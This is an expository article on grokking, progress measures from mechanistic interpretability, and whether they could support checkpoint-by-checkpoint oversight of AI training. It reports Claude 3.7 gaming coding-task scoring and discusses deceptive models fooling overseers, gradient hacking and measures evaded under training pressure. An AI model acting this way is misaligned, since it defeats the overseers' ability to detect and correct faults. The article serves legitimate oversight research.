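# Grokking and hidden progress measures: does gradual change inside a network make checkpoint-by-checkpoint oversight possible?

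## Grokking, and the plan to check a model at every checkpoint

Some neural networks fit their training examples early, keep failing on new examples for a long time, and then abruptly improve on them. This pattern is called grokking. Researchers at OpenAI first described it in 2022, in small networks that did arithmetic. In the best-studied cases, the part of the network responsible for the improvement had been forming gradually, well before any test of the network's answers showed a change.

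The pattern matters for checkpoint oversight, a proposal for overseeing advanced AI systems in which a developer inspects each saved version of a model for unacceptable properties and continues training only if that version passes. Each inspection relies on the earlier ones having gone well, so the model must change slowly enough between inspections for the inspector to keep up. A grokking network's answers seem to change too quickly to meet that condition, but its weights may change slowly enough.

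### Weights, gradient steps and checkpoints

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights, which start at random values. During training, a program runs a batch of examples through the network and computes the loss, a number that grows with the error in the network's outputs. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each such update is called a gradient step. A training run consists of thousands or millions of these steps, and from time to time the developer saves the full set of weights as a checkpoint. The developer can load a checkpoint, test it, examine its internals, or discard the later steps and resume training from it.

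Accuracy is a cruder score than loss because it counts only the share of right answers, whereas the usual loss also penalizes a network heavily for giving wrong answers a high probability. A network can therefore improve on one measure for a while without improving on the other. Researchers compute both scores separately on the training data and on held-back test (or validation) data. A network generalizes if it does well on the held-back data, and it has overfitted if it does well only on the training data. In the extreme case of overfitting, it has stored the answers without finding any rule.

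Once a network has stored the answers, its training loss is close to zero, but weight decay can keep changing it. Weight decay steadily shrinks the weights and so favours solutions that need less weight. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) shows the effect in a toy network that read strings of thirty 1s and 0s and had to report whether the first three digits contained an odd number of 1s. The other 27 digits were noise. Trained on a fixed set of 1,200 strings, the network first memorized them. It had large weights on digits all along the string and did no better than guessing on new strings. Then the weights shrank enough to raise the training loss slightly, and accuracy on new strings rose sharply. By then the weights on the noise digits had almost vanished. Most weights had moved smoothly from one solution to the other, and the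 sharp improvement came when weight decay removed the last of those on the noise digits.

A circuit remained, which is a group of components inside a network that together carry out one computation. Researchers have also worked out in detail the circuit that grokked networks use for one kind of arithmetic. A behavioural check, which uses only a network's outputs, would have detected almost nothing in the toy case until the end. An internal check examines the weights or the activations, which are the intermediate numbers a network computes. Anyone who tracked the weights on the 27 noise digits would have seen them shrink, but would have had to know which digits were noise.

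### The discovery of grokking

Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, two researchers at OpenAI, discovered grokking by accident, according to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024). They wanted to find out how many solved addition problems a language model must see before it can add any two numbers. At first, their models memorized the problems and failed on new ones. Then the researchers left some runs going for days instead of the hours they had intended, and found that the models could add.

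In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) studied this in a controlled experiment and named the effect, using a word from Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*. They trained networks to fill in the blanks of a table. In the best-known run, the table was for division modulo 97, which uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 96 and wraps round after the last, as a clock wraps round after 12. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 times 49 is 98, which wraps round to 1. Excluding division by zero, the table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries. The researchers trained on a random half of these and kept the rest for validation.

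The network was a small transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols. It received each number as a bare symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 follows 4 or that the symbols stood for numbers at all. Power and colleagues compare the task to a Sudoku.

The network got nearly all the training entries right within 1,000 gradient steps. It showed very little sign of generalizing to the held-back entries until about step 100,000, and it got nearly all of those right only close to step 1,000,000. Its loss on the held-back entries rose from around step 100 to around step 100,000, so by that measure it was getting worse at division for almost the whole time before it got better. Most engineers would have stopped the run long before it generalized. The result led Hattie Zhou, an AI researcher who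 was not involved, to ask in MIT Technology Review, "Can we ever be confident that models have stopped learning?"

How abrupt the change looks depends somewhat on the scale. Power and colleagues plot training steps on a logarithmic scale, so the interval from 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps takes up the same space as the interval from 100 to 1,000. On a linear scale, by their own figures, the climb took up most of the run. It was sudden compared with the training before it. Whether an inspector would also have found it sudden depends on how often they checked the model.

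Grokking is also sensitive to the task and the amount of training data. Power and colleagues found the long delay to be typical only when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalize. With more data, the training and validation curves stayed close together. On a table of the ways to rearrange five objects, with 25 to 30 per cent of the entries in training, taking away another 1 per cent raised the median time to generalization by 40 to 50 per cent. On some tables the network did not generalize. It only memorized the training entries for one cubic formula, even when given 95 per cent of the table.

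Weight decay more than halved the data a network needed, compared with most of the other adjustments the researchers tried. Yet they switched it off for the famous run to bring out how late generalization can begin, so the account from the toy case, in which weight decay clears away the memorized solution, cannot be the whole explanation. Pearce and colleagues trained over a thousand models on their 1s and 0s and found that the delay appeared only in a narrow range of settings. With too little weight decay the network never got past memorizing, with more it grokked, with more again it generalized straight away, and beyond that it learned nothing. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic. Ordinary training can therefore produce a long flat curve followed by a jump, but these results don't establish how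 often that happens in large models.

### An overseer made from an earlier version

The oversight plan predates the discovery of grokking. AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger developed it from a proposal by Paul Christiano in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). Hubinger worries that a model could perform well throughout training and still do something unacceptable on an input it hasn't yet received. Acceptable behavior doesn't have to be good. It includes honest mistakes and failing to do anything interesting, but should exclude behavior such as deceiving the people in charge.

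A clean test record gives limited protection against such a model. Hubinger considers the simplest case, in which a model has some fixed chance of misbehaving on each input and the inputs it meets in use resemble those in training. If every rate of misbehaviour seemed equally likely beforehand, and the model has since behaved well on n inputs, the chance that it misbehaves at least once on the next m inputs is m/(m + n + 1). After a million clean trials, the chance of at least one misbehaviour in the next million uses is about one half.

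A model that misbehaves only in certain situations is harder to catch. For example, it might misbehave only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody had published. No tester could write that input, but someone might publish the factors after the model was in use. Hubinger concludes that a developer will find it very hard to get any meaningful guarantee without looking inside the model.

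To inspect a model more capable than the people who built it, Hubinger proposes using a person who can consult a copy of the model as an assistant. He writes this combination as Amp(M), for an amplified version of the model M. If M is deceptive, the assistant is too, which Hubinger calls the recursion problem. His solution, the core of checkpoint oversight, is to require the guarantee to hold only along the paths that training could actually take, not for an arbitrary bad model. An early version of the model on such a path, if it is trustworthy, can then help to inspect later ones.

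Let r be the smallest number of steps after which oversight by an old version starts to fail. Starting from a trusted version Mᵢ, the developer trains for r − 1 steps and then uses Amp(Mᵢ) to inspect the checkpoints in between. If something unacceptable has appeared, the developer finds where by binary search, inspecting the midpoint, keeping the half in which good turns to bad, and repeating. For a thousand checkpoints, about ten inspections are enough. The developer then goes back to the last good version and retrains from there in a way that avoids the fault.

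According to one of Hubinger's footnotes, r counts the steps until a model could fool the old version into passing it, not the steps until it could become unacceptable. So the plan tolerates faults that appear between two checks, provided they are still detectable at the second check.

In *Gradient hacking* (2019), Hubinger describes how a deceptive model might escape detection if the developer can inspect it only once, at the end of training. If the model knows this, it might behave so as to steer its own gradient steps until the same bad behaviour is built in as a fixed habit, with no deceptive thinking left for an inspector to find. Hubinger proposes running transparency tools, which are methods for reading what goes on inside a network, throughout training. The tools would have to be efficient enough to run repeatedly. He thinks this may be manageable if developers train very large models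 on very large batches, which reduces the number of steps. He also recommends work on comparing two similar models, since a developer could compare the versions before and after each gradient step.

A year later, Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, made the idea part of a complete training scheme with "intermittent oversight". The model learns to imitate Amp(M), a person who can consult the model, so the target improves as the model does. Whenever the target changes, a person with access to a previous version of the model inspects the current one, using transparency tools and deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour. The inspections must be frequent enough to catch deception as soon as it starts, because a deceptive model may begin to hide the evidence. Hubinger acknowledges that deceptive thinking could be hard to spot that early, and suggests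 checking for a simpler property that rules deception out.

He also concedes two weaknesses. The overseer is always at least as strong as the targets the model has imitated, but the model may become stronger than those targets by implementing the same skill more efficiently. Hiding may also be easier than finding, in which case even a stronger overseer would fail.

Parts of the plan have since reached companies that build frontier models. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) describes an approach in which the developer audits a model at several points in fine-tuning, the later stage of training that shapes a model's conduct. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, the developer looks for the cause, rewinds as far as necessary and trains again. Tests of partly trained versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 had already found the model gaming the scoring on coding tasks, and adjustments to fine-tuning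 partly fixed the problem. This approach uses about half a dozen different tests of the current model instead of a trusted predecessor's judgment, so it depends less on slow change than Hubinger's plan does and more on the quality of the tests.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) comes closer to a gate, since it calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. Recent incidents also strengthen the case for checking early. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught some of them, because they arose much earlier in development.

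Frequent checking has drawbacks that Hubinger's early sketch leaves out. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes a fixed testing period before a developer may use any new checkpoint internally. annawang also considers delaying the next round of training, but decides against it because developers would respond by testing fewer checkpoints, and better methods would accumulate during the wait. That accumulation would be a problem for anyone who relies on gradual change, since the next run could then make a larger leap.

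Repeated testing creates another problem. If a developer runs the same tests on many snapshots and steers training until most of them pass, the final model will pass, but *nostalgebraist's shortform* argues that this is no longer clear evidence of alignment. Anthropic accepts that its own plan has this problem. It estimates that a developer with many good and varied tests might repeat the process thousands of times before the tests become unreliable, but that a handful of rounds could be too many with two or three tests and some bad luck.

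### The induction and its weak step

Hubinger's plan has the form of a proof by induction. To prove a statement for every whole number, mathematicians prove it for the first, then prove that if it holds for one number, it also holds for the next. Let M₀, M₁, …, Mₙ be the versions of the model at successive inspections.

1. M₀ is acceptable.
2. If Mₖ is acceptable, an overseer built on Mₖ inspects Mₖ₊₁. Either Mₖ₊₁ is acceptable too, or the overseer catches the fault and the developer retrains from an earlier point.
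3. Therefore the final model, Mₙ, is acceptable.

The first line is easy to establish, because an untrained network is just random numbers and cannot deceive anybody. The third line follows from the other two. The argument therefore depends on the second, which must hold at every inspection, because one undetected failure leaves a corrupted overseer in charge of everything after it. Small error rates add up. If each of a thousand inspections carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance that a fault arises and slips through, the chance of at least one such failure is about 63 per cent.

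The second line depends on the assumption that change is gradual. Let h(M) be how well a model M could hide a fault, and s(M) how well hidden a fault can be before an overseer built on M misses it. The overseer is always one version behind the model it inspects, so the inspection of Mₖ₊₁ succeeds if h(Mₖ₊₁) is smaller than s(Mₖ). Even if s(Mₖ) is well above h(Mₖ), the next inspection works only if h grows by less than the margin, s(Mₖ) − h(Mₖ), from one version to the next. Hubinger's r expresses the assumption in training steps, as the time the model needs to use up the margin.

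Gradient steps are small by design, which guarantees that the weights change gradually. It doesn't guarantee that h does, because h describes what the model can do. As in the toy network with the 27 noise digits, weights can drift smoothly for a long time and produce most of the visible effect at the end.

A developer would also have to estimate r, most naturally by measuring how fast the model has been changing, and space the inspections accordingly. That estimate can mislead. Suppose an overseer ran behavioural checks on the division network every 10,000 steps. The first nine or ten reports would be nearly identical, with almost perfect accuracy on the training entries, close to chance accuracy on the held-back entries, and slowly rising loss on the held-back entries. The overseer would reasonably conclude that the network had settled into memorizing and that checks could be rarer. If they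 then put off the next check until step 1,000,000, they would find that the network had mastered division in the meantime.

An overseer who checked every 10,000 steps would have done better, since the climb was long enough for a check to catch it partway. That would be soon enough for division, because a half-formed ability to divide does no harm and the network can't conceal it. But Hubinger's plan depends on catching the ability to fool the overseer, and the first visible sign of that may come too late, because from then on the overseer can put little trust in the checks. The overseer needs a warning during the flat part of the curve, when behavioural checks of the division network gave none.

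The plan therefore needs a quantity that changes while the model's behaviour stays the same, and that an overseer can measure at the time without knowing in advance what the model is about to learn. There are three views on whether grokking shows that such a quantity exists. The first treats the circuit's gradual formation as evidence that it does, and holds that internal checks can restore the gradual change the induction requires. The second accepts the same hidden progress but concludes, more pessimistically, that a model can keep giving the same test results while it learns something new internally. The third is that much of the jump comes from how the outputs are scored, and that a finer measure of the same outputs would have shown the network improving before its accuracy changed.

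## The view that gradual internal change makes checkpoint checks workable

The optimistic reading of grokking rests largely on a study of a small network that adds two numbers. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm the network had learned, then went back through its checkpoints to see when that algorithm had formed. It had been forming for about 8,000 passes through the training data before the network's answers to new problems improved. If dangerous abilities form in the same way, an overseer who examines a model's internals would have time to act, even if tests of the model's answers gave no warning.

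### How the network adds

Nanda and colleagues trained a single-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) ordered pairs, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest. The network's embedding, which works as a lookup table, turns each number into a list of 128 values. Four attention heads then bring together information about the two numbers, and 512 neurons process the result. A final set of weights gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a logit. The network assigns higher probabilities to answers with higher logits.

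Training ran for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Each gradient step used all of the data, so an epoch was a single step. The researchers set weight decay to 1, a high value. The network soon got all the training pairs right. Its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about epoch 10,000, then rose to nearly 100 per cent. Four more runs from different random starting weights followed the same pattern.

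The network treats each number as an angle and adds by rotating, a method it learned without being given it. Nanda and Lieberum (2022), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, an earlier write-up of the project, stress that they didn't predict this algorithm and found it only by studying the weights.

Suppose each step of 1 corresponds to 14/113 of a full turn. The number 100 is then 1,400/113 of a turn from the start, which is twelve whole turns and 44/113 of another. Whole turns don't change the final direction, so 100 sits at 44/113. By the same rule, 50 sits at 22/113, and the two angles add up to 66/113. The correct answer to 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113, and 37 also sits at 66/113. Adding angles on a circle automatically handles the wrapping round that makes modular addition awkward to learn from a table.

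The 14 in this example is the frequency, k. A network can't store an angle as such, but it can store the angle's sine and cosine. Writing w for 2πk/113, the algorithm has four steps:

1. The embedding turns the inputs a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these values and combine the products, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
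3. For each possible answer c, the final weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
4. The network does all this at several frequencies and adds up the results to get the logit for c.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero, which happens here only if c is the correct answer. Most of these steps are easy for a neural network, because a lookup table can hold any function of a single number and the last two steps are weighted sums. The multiplication in step 2 is the hard part, and the network does it with the attention heads and with neurons that output zero when their input is negative.

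A single frequency would give the right answer, but by a very small margin. At frequency 14, the answers 8 above and 8 below the correct one point in almost the same direction as it, only 1/113 of a turn away. Each scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985, so the correct answer leads by about 0.0015. Because probabilities depend on the differences between logits, the network needs a lead of 10 to make the correct answer 22,000 times as likely as each of these two. It would have to multiply its output by about 6,500, and weight decay discourages such large outputs.

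A second frequency rules out answers that are off by 8. They score −0.990 at frequency 35, so their total over the two frequencies is about 0.01, while the correct answer's total is 2. Answers off by 16 still score high, with 0.994 at frequency 14 and 0.961 at frequency 35, but frequency 52 gives them about −0.65. The network in the main run used five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Their waves reinforce each other at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and no other answer more than 2.59, so multiplying the scores by about 4 would give the correct answer a lead of about 10.

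The particular frequencies seem to be arbitrary. The four other runs settled on three or four each, and each run had a different set.

### Removing parts to test the explanation

Nanda and colleagues checked their account of the network in several ways. Of the 56 frequencies that the embedding could have used, only six had any significant strength, and the later parts of the network used five of these. The researchers then fitted five waves, cos(w(a+b−c)) at each of those five frequencies, to the network's logits, of which there are about 1.4 million, one for each possible answer to each pair of inputs. The waves accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the logits.

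A good fit shows that the waves are present, but not that the network depends on them. To test for dependence, the researchers used ablation, which means removing part of a network's computation and measuring the change in loss. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When they removed everything except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70 per cent from an already tiny value, so the reduced network was better at addition than the whole one.

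They also tested the link between the neurons and the logits. If their account is right, the final weights should use only ten quantities from the 512 neurons, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the loss. Removing only those ten raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability. Finally, they replaced 433 of the neurons with simple formulas, each using sines and cosines of a single frequency. The loss rose by 3 per cent and the accuracy did not change.

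The results held in the four other runs, where removing the key frequencies also left the network worse than chance and removing the rest improved it. Few claims about the inside of a neural network have this much support. Because the researchers know what the ability consists of, they can look for it at any earlier checkpoint, which makes the addition network the best available test of whether an overseer could have watched an ability form.

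### Two measures of a forming circuit

In work on a different task, Barak and colleagues had introduced progress measures, numbers that improve smoothly before a sudden change in behaviour. Nanda and colleagues turned their ablations into two such measures. Both start from the network's logits for all 12,769 pairs, which form a 113-by-113 table for each possible answer. A Fourier transform rewrites each table as a sum of waves in a and b, much as it can break a sound into pure tones.

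To compute a checkpoint's restricted loss, the researchers keep the constant term and the 20 wave terms for the five key frequencies, set the rest to zero, and calculate the loss from what remains. A low restricted loss means that the rotation circuit can already do addition if nothing interferes with it. Nanda and Lieberum found almost the same restricted loss on training pairs as on test pairs, as expected if memorized answers do not affect it.

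To calculate excluded loss, the researchers do the reverse. They remove only the wave terms at the key frequencies and calculate the loss on the training pairs alone. Memorized answers should be spread over the whole range of waves, so removing these terms should barely affect a network that has only memorized, but it should make a network that uses the rotation circuit do much worse. If excluded loss is far above the ordinary training loss, most of the network's success on the training pairs comes from the circuit.

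With these measures, Nanda and colleagues divided the main run into three phases, followed by a stable period.

| Measure | Memorization (to epoch 1,400) | Circuit formation (to epoch 9,400) | Cleanup (to epoch 14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | falls | flat | low |
| Test loss | high | flat and high | drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Restricted loss | high | begins to fall | keeps falling |
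| Sum of squared weights | rises | falls | falls sharply |
| Sparsity in the Fourier basis | roughly flat | rises slowly | rises sharply |

During circuit formation, the network's scores on the training and test pairs stay about the same, but the way it gets its training answers changes. Memorizing about 3,800 separate answers takes larger weights than computing them by rotation for the same loss, so weight decay favours the circuit. The circuit gradually takes over, and the training loss stays low throughout, which surprised Nanda and Lieberum.

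Test loss stays high in the meantime because the memorized part still adds noise to the logits on unfamiliar pairs. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the method to other operations, also explains the delay this way, with the general algorithm in place but obscured by the remains of memorization until cleanup. Before cleanup, restricting a checkpoint to its key frequencies improves its accuracy. A theoretical treatment, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), likewise describes memorization followed by two stages in which weight decay prunes the noise and refines the waves.

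Nanda and Lieberum conclude that the addition network was making systematic progress before it grokked. Its embedding had clearly begun to concentrate on a few frequencies by epoch 7,000, some 2,000 epochs before grokking, and excluded loss had been climbing for much longer. These results rule out the explanation that the network, having fitted its training data, drifted at random among equally good solutions until it happened on one that generalized. In that case an overseer would have had no warning, because there would have been nothing to see before the network reached that solution.

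Excluded loss also gave no false alarm in a run without weight decay, where it did not rise and the network never generalized. Nanda and colleagues plot only one typical run of this kind, which is little evidence of how often false alarms might occur. In a two-layer transformer, where the loss curves were more erratic, excluded loss again changed fairly smoothly before grokking.

Some internal measures did not change smoothly, however. Sparsity in the Fourier basis, which measures how concentrated the weights are on a few frequencies, rose slowly for most of the run and then sharply during cleanup, just as the network's behaviour changed. An overseer who tracked only sparsity would have seen a jump. The sum of squared weights also fell much faster during cleanup than before it.

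Restricted loss began to fall before test loss did, but its curve bent when grokking began. Nanda and Lieberum, who called it trig loss, saw it drop abruptly between about epochs 8,000 and 12,000. Test loss dropped between about epochs 9,000 and 13,000, so the steepest part of the fall in restricted loss provided only about 1,000 epochs of warning. The case for gradual change depends mostly on excluded loss, which rose throughout circuit formation and had levelled off by the time test loss fell.

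### The induction with an internal measure

The weak step in Hubinger's induction is the assumption that a model's ability to hide a fault grows slowly enough between inspections. Flat scores on behavioural tests can't establish this. The addition network suggests repairing the step by replacing the behavioural score with an internal measure. Nanda and colleagues do not make the argument below, which is a reconstruction of how that would work.

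Let p(M) be a measure that rises as a model M develops the mechanism behind some unacceptable behaviour. Let θ be the danger level, below which M cannot yet produce the behaviour. Let δ be the most that p can rise between consecutive inspections.

1. M₀ is acceptable, and p(M₀) is below θ − δ.
2. If Mₖ is acceptable and p(Mₖ) is below θ − δ, then p(Mₖ₊₁) is below θ, so Mₖ₊₁ is still acceptable when the overseer measures it. If p(Mₖ₊₁) is also below θ − δ, training continues. If it isn't, the developer goes back to Mₖ and retrains in a way that avoids the rise.
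3. Therefore the final model, Mₙ, is acceptable.

The developer stops training before the model reaches the safety threshold, so the overseer never has to examine a model that has passed it. The original plan tolerated a detectable fault, but in this one the overseer finds the mechanism while it is only partly formed, before a model could use it to deceive anyone.

Suppose that the unacceptable behaviour were addition modulo 113, and that an overseer inspected the network every 1,000 epochs. Eight inspections, from epoch 2,000 to epoch 9,000, would fall within circuit formation. A behavioural check would give almost the same poor result on the test pairs each time, but excluded loss would rise, so the overseer could stop the run thousands of epochs before the network could add.

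The repair also gives the overseer less to do. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* notes that the original plan has more leeway if the overseeing model has less to do and detects problems better. Taking a reading and comparing it with a limit is less work than judging whether a more capable model is trustworthy. In a very large network, an earlier version of the model might still have to help compute the reading, but the plan would depend less on its judgment.

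Nanda and Lieberum were less hopeful about testing a model repeatedly during training. They thought that continuous tests for deception might work if a system first tried to deceive and did it badly, but would fail if it went quickly from not trying to deceiving better than any human. The repaired induction answers that worry only if the measure p meets five conditions:

1. It moves before behaviour does.
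2. It moves little between inspections.
3. The overseer can compute it at the time.
4. It covers every route by which training could lead to the bad outcome.
5. It stays truthful under training pressure.

### Whether a measure could meet the conditions

The addition network provides good evidence for early movement, since excluded loss began to rise about 8,000 epochs before test loss fell. Memorization ended at around epoch 1,400 in all five runs, but circuit formation and cleanup came at different times, so the length of the warning varied. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict when the transition will happen. The repaired induction does not require predicting that time if the overseer knows the danger level θ. For the addition network, the overseer would need to know how far excluded loss can rise before the answers to new problems improve.

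On a simpler task, the measures gave almost no warning. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, trained networks to report whether exactly one of two numbers from 0 to 47 was odd. In one example, the network fitted its training data by epoch 375 but did not reach 95 per cent accuracy on new pairs until about epoch 9,600. Lin and Wang adapted the measures from the addition network to this task and tested them on four runs with clear grokking. Restricted loss stayed near chance for almost the whole plateau and began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss. Excluded loss kept falling until around the transition, when it began to rise.

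An overseer who inspected such a network every 1,000 epochs would have about a one in twenty chance of checking it during those 50 epochs. The rule was simple, and the researchers knew exactly which pattern in the outputs to look for, so a poor choice of target doesn't obviously explain the failure. The result shows that a long delay before generalization can occur without a long rise in these measures. It doesn't show how common short warnings are, because the researchers used a different kind of network and selected runs with a long plateau and a quick rise.

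How much a measure changes between inspections depends partly on how often the inspections happen. Even the sharp changes in the addition network took thousands of epochs. Cleanup lasted 4,600, so an overseer who checked every 100 would have had 46 chances to catch it. The danger, as with the division network, is that the overseer will check less often after a long flat stretch. An overseer who relied on a measure like sparsity, which changes most when behaviour does, would be prone to the same mistake. The researchers learned that excluded loss was the steadier measure by plotting several measures over a complete run. An overseer partway through the first such run would not have had a complete run on which to compare them.

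Nanda and Lieberum suspected that rapid change is normal for circuits with several interdependent parts. While every part is rough, improving one does little to reduce the loss, so training changes it slowly. As one part improves, the others become more useful, and they all develop faster. If so, a measure of the whole circuit would tend to accelerate towards the end, and δ would have to allow for the period of fastest change. A measure might still work if it registered the slow early growth, as excluded loss did.

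Computing the measure during training is harder. Both restricted and excluded loss, as defined for the main run, use the five key frequencies, which the researchers identified in the finished network, so nobody would have had them at epoch 5,000. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers usually derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints.

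Nanda and colleagues partly answer this objection in a footnote. An overseer can compute excluded loss for each of the 56 possible frequencies and take the highest value, instead of using the final frequencies. The researchers report that the resulting curves look broadly similar. This version doesn't require knowing which frequencies the network will end up using, so it could have worked during training. The overseer would still have to know that the network would add by combining waves. Both measures also use the network's outputs for every possible pair of inputs, which is easy with 12,769 pairs but impossible with all the texts a language model could receive.

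Other researchers are trying to predict the mechanism itself. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) aims to explain why training on modular addition produces waves by deriving the structure of the weights from statistics of the training data. An earlier theoretical analysis had to assume that waves were relevant. If researchers could make such derivations for an unfamiliar task, an overseer could choose a measure before training began. So far the work concerns modular addition, for which the mechanism was already known.

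Lin and Wang found an earlier sign of change in their networks, but an overseer couldn't read it directly from a checkpoint. They copied the network at many points along the plateau, raised or lowered weight decay for 500 epochs, returned it to its original value, and recorded how much sooner or later each copy generalized. Early in the plateau, the size of the change in weight decay had no consistent effect on the delay. Later, stronger weight decay reliably made generalization come sooner and weaker weight decay delayed it. This consistent response appeared about 4,000 epochs before the unaltered network reached 90 per cent accuracy on new pairs. To observe it, however, the researchers had to train the copies until they generalized, so an overseer using this method would have to create the dangerous model to find out whether it was coming.

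Coverage looks better for modular addition than for other tasks. Every network that Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay and that generalized used some form of the rotation algorithm. This was true for one and two layers, different moduli, and different amounts of training data. A check that takes the highest excluded loss over all frequencies would therefore cover many versions of that algorithm.

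But one of the measures worked less well when the researchers replaced weight decay with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training so that the network can't rely on any one of them. The networks trained with dropout also learned to add more than 99 per cent of pairs correctly, but their embeddings were not sparse in the Fourier basis, so an overseer watching for a sparse embedding would have missed the ability. On a scale where 0 means that all frequencies are equally strong, these embeddings scored between 0.19 and 0.26, compared with at least 0.55 for the networks trained with weight decay.

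Changing the operation can have a similar effect. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) introduces two measures for networks that learn various kinds of modular arithmetic. One tracks how few frequencies dominate, and works well for addition. The other tracks whether the network relies mainly on sines or mainly on cosines at each frequency, and works well for multiplication. Addition and multiplication modulo a prime are closely related, and the same kind of network learned both. Deception could take many more forms, and if an overseer chose a measure that missed the relevant one, the reading would be low, just as it would be for a safe model.

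Nanda and colleagues suggest three ways their approach might extend to large models. The most ambitious is to explain large parts of a model's behaviour in full and use the parts of each mechanism as measures, as they did for addition. They are unsure whether this will ever be possible. A more modest approach, which they find relatively plausible, is to study complete mechanisms in small models and use them to recognize fragments in larger ones. This has already helped explain how medium-sized language models learn from examples in their input. The third is to find measures that do not depend on the task, or that automated tools can compute even if no person understands them.

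A measure that worked for any task would do the most to solve the problems of timing and coverage, because an overseer could use it without knowing what was forming. Nanda and colleagues had no such measure, and their analysis of a single small network took a lot of manual work. In a later comment on his write-up with Lieberum, Nanda called the techniques very specific to modular addition and not very useful on real models. He also warned that people underestimate how much harder it is to interpret even a one-layer language model.

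The addition network offers no evidence on whether a measure would stay accurate under training pressure. Training rewarded correct answers and small weights, not a low excluded loss, so the measure could track the circuit without training working against it. An overseer who uses a measure to decide which models to keep puts pressure on that measure. Nanda and Lieberum discuss the extreme case, in which a developer adds the output of an automatic deception detector to the loss. They expect this to fail badly by default, because gradient descent would satisfy the detector without removing the deception.

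Under the repaired induction, the developer doesn't have to train on the measure, but does discard any model whose reading is too high and retrain until the reading stays low. This applies less pressure than training on the measure, but as with repeated behavioural tests, many rounds could still favour models that have the mechanism in a form the measure doesn't detect. The risk is greater if the retraining targets the reading instead of its cause.

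Defenders of the plan can reply that the measure has to work only on models that are not yet deceptive. Such models are not trying to fool the overseer, so the problem is the ordinary one of training that overfits to a test. Nanda and Lieberum give a reason to act at this stage. Like Hubinger, they worry that a deceptive model could steer its own training, so they think the only protection would be to prevent such a model from forming. They also suggest training the addition network on excluded loss itself and studying the resulting circuit, which would begin to test how well a measure still works when a network is trained on it. If the network still learned to add while its excluded loss stayed low, an overseer would have a small, fully inspectable example of a network that had learned to evade a measure.

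## The view that hidden progress shows only what behavioural tests miss

The addition network also supports a more pessimistic reading. During circuit formation, its scores barely moved while it replaced memorized answers with a method for computing them. On this view, the run mainly shows that a network can change its method without changing its results. Researchers devised the measures that reveal the change only after reverse-engineering the finished network, which an overseer would not have in the middle of a run.

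Nanda and Lieberum draw a similar lesson about loss. Researchers usually predict what a model will learn by assuming that training finds something with low loss, but that doesn't help when two different mechanisms have about the same loss. They worry about deception in particular, because a deceptive model has a reason to give exactly the answers an aligned model would. The two would then get the same loss, and nobody could tell them apart by watching it.

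### Abrupt circuits and missing warning signs

They expect abrupt learning to carry over to large language models, so their safety argument doesn't depend on grokking itself. They think grokking is probably irrelevant to these models, which rarely see the same example twice. Even with a constant supply of new examples, their small networks learned several tasks abruptly, with training and test performance improving together. Grokking appeared only when they limited the data and added weight decay.

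One of these tasks was ordinary addition of five-digit numbers. Nanda and colleagues generated new sums throughout training, so the network almost never saw the same one twice. The answers have six digits, counting a leading 0 or 1, and the loss on each digit had its own sudden drop. The average loss over all six digits showed only a few small bumps. One drop, around step 270, was invisible in the average because it overlapped with the end of an earlier one. Nanda and Lieberum suspect that the smooth loss curves of large models consist of many such drops, each too small to notice.

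If Nanda and Lieberum are right, a developer could see steady overall progress while particular abilities arrived abruptly. They mention deception and situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it. Developers would be less likely to get warning shots, the early, clumsy failures that alert people to a problem before it becomes serious. Nanda and Lieberum therefore have doubts about continuous testing for deception.

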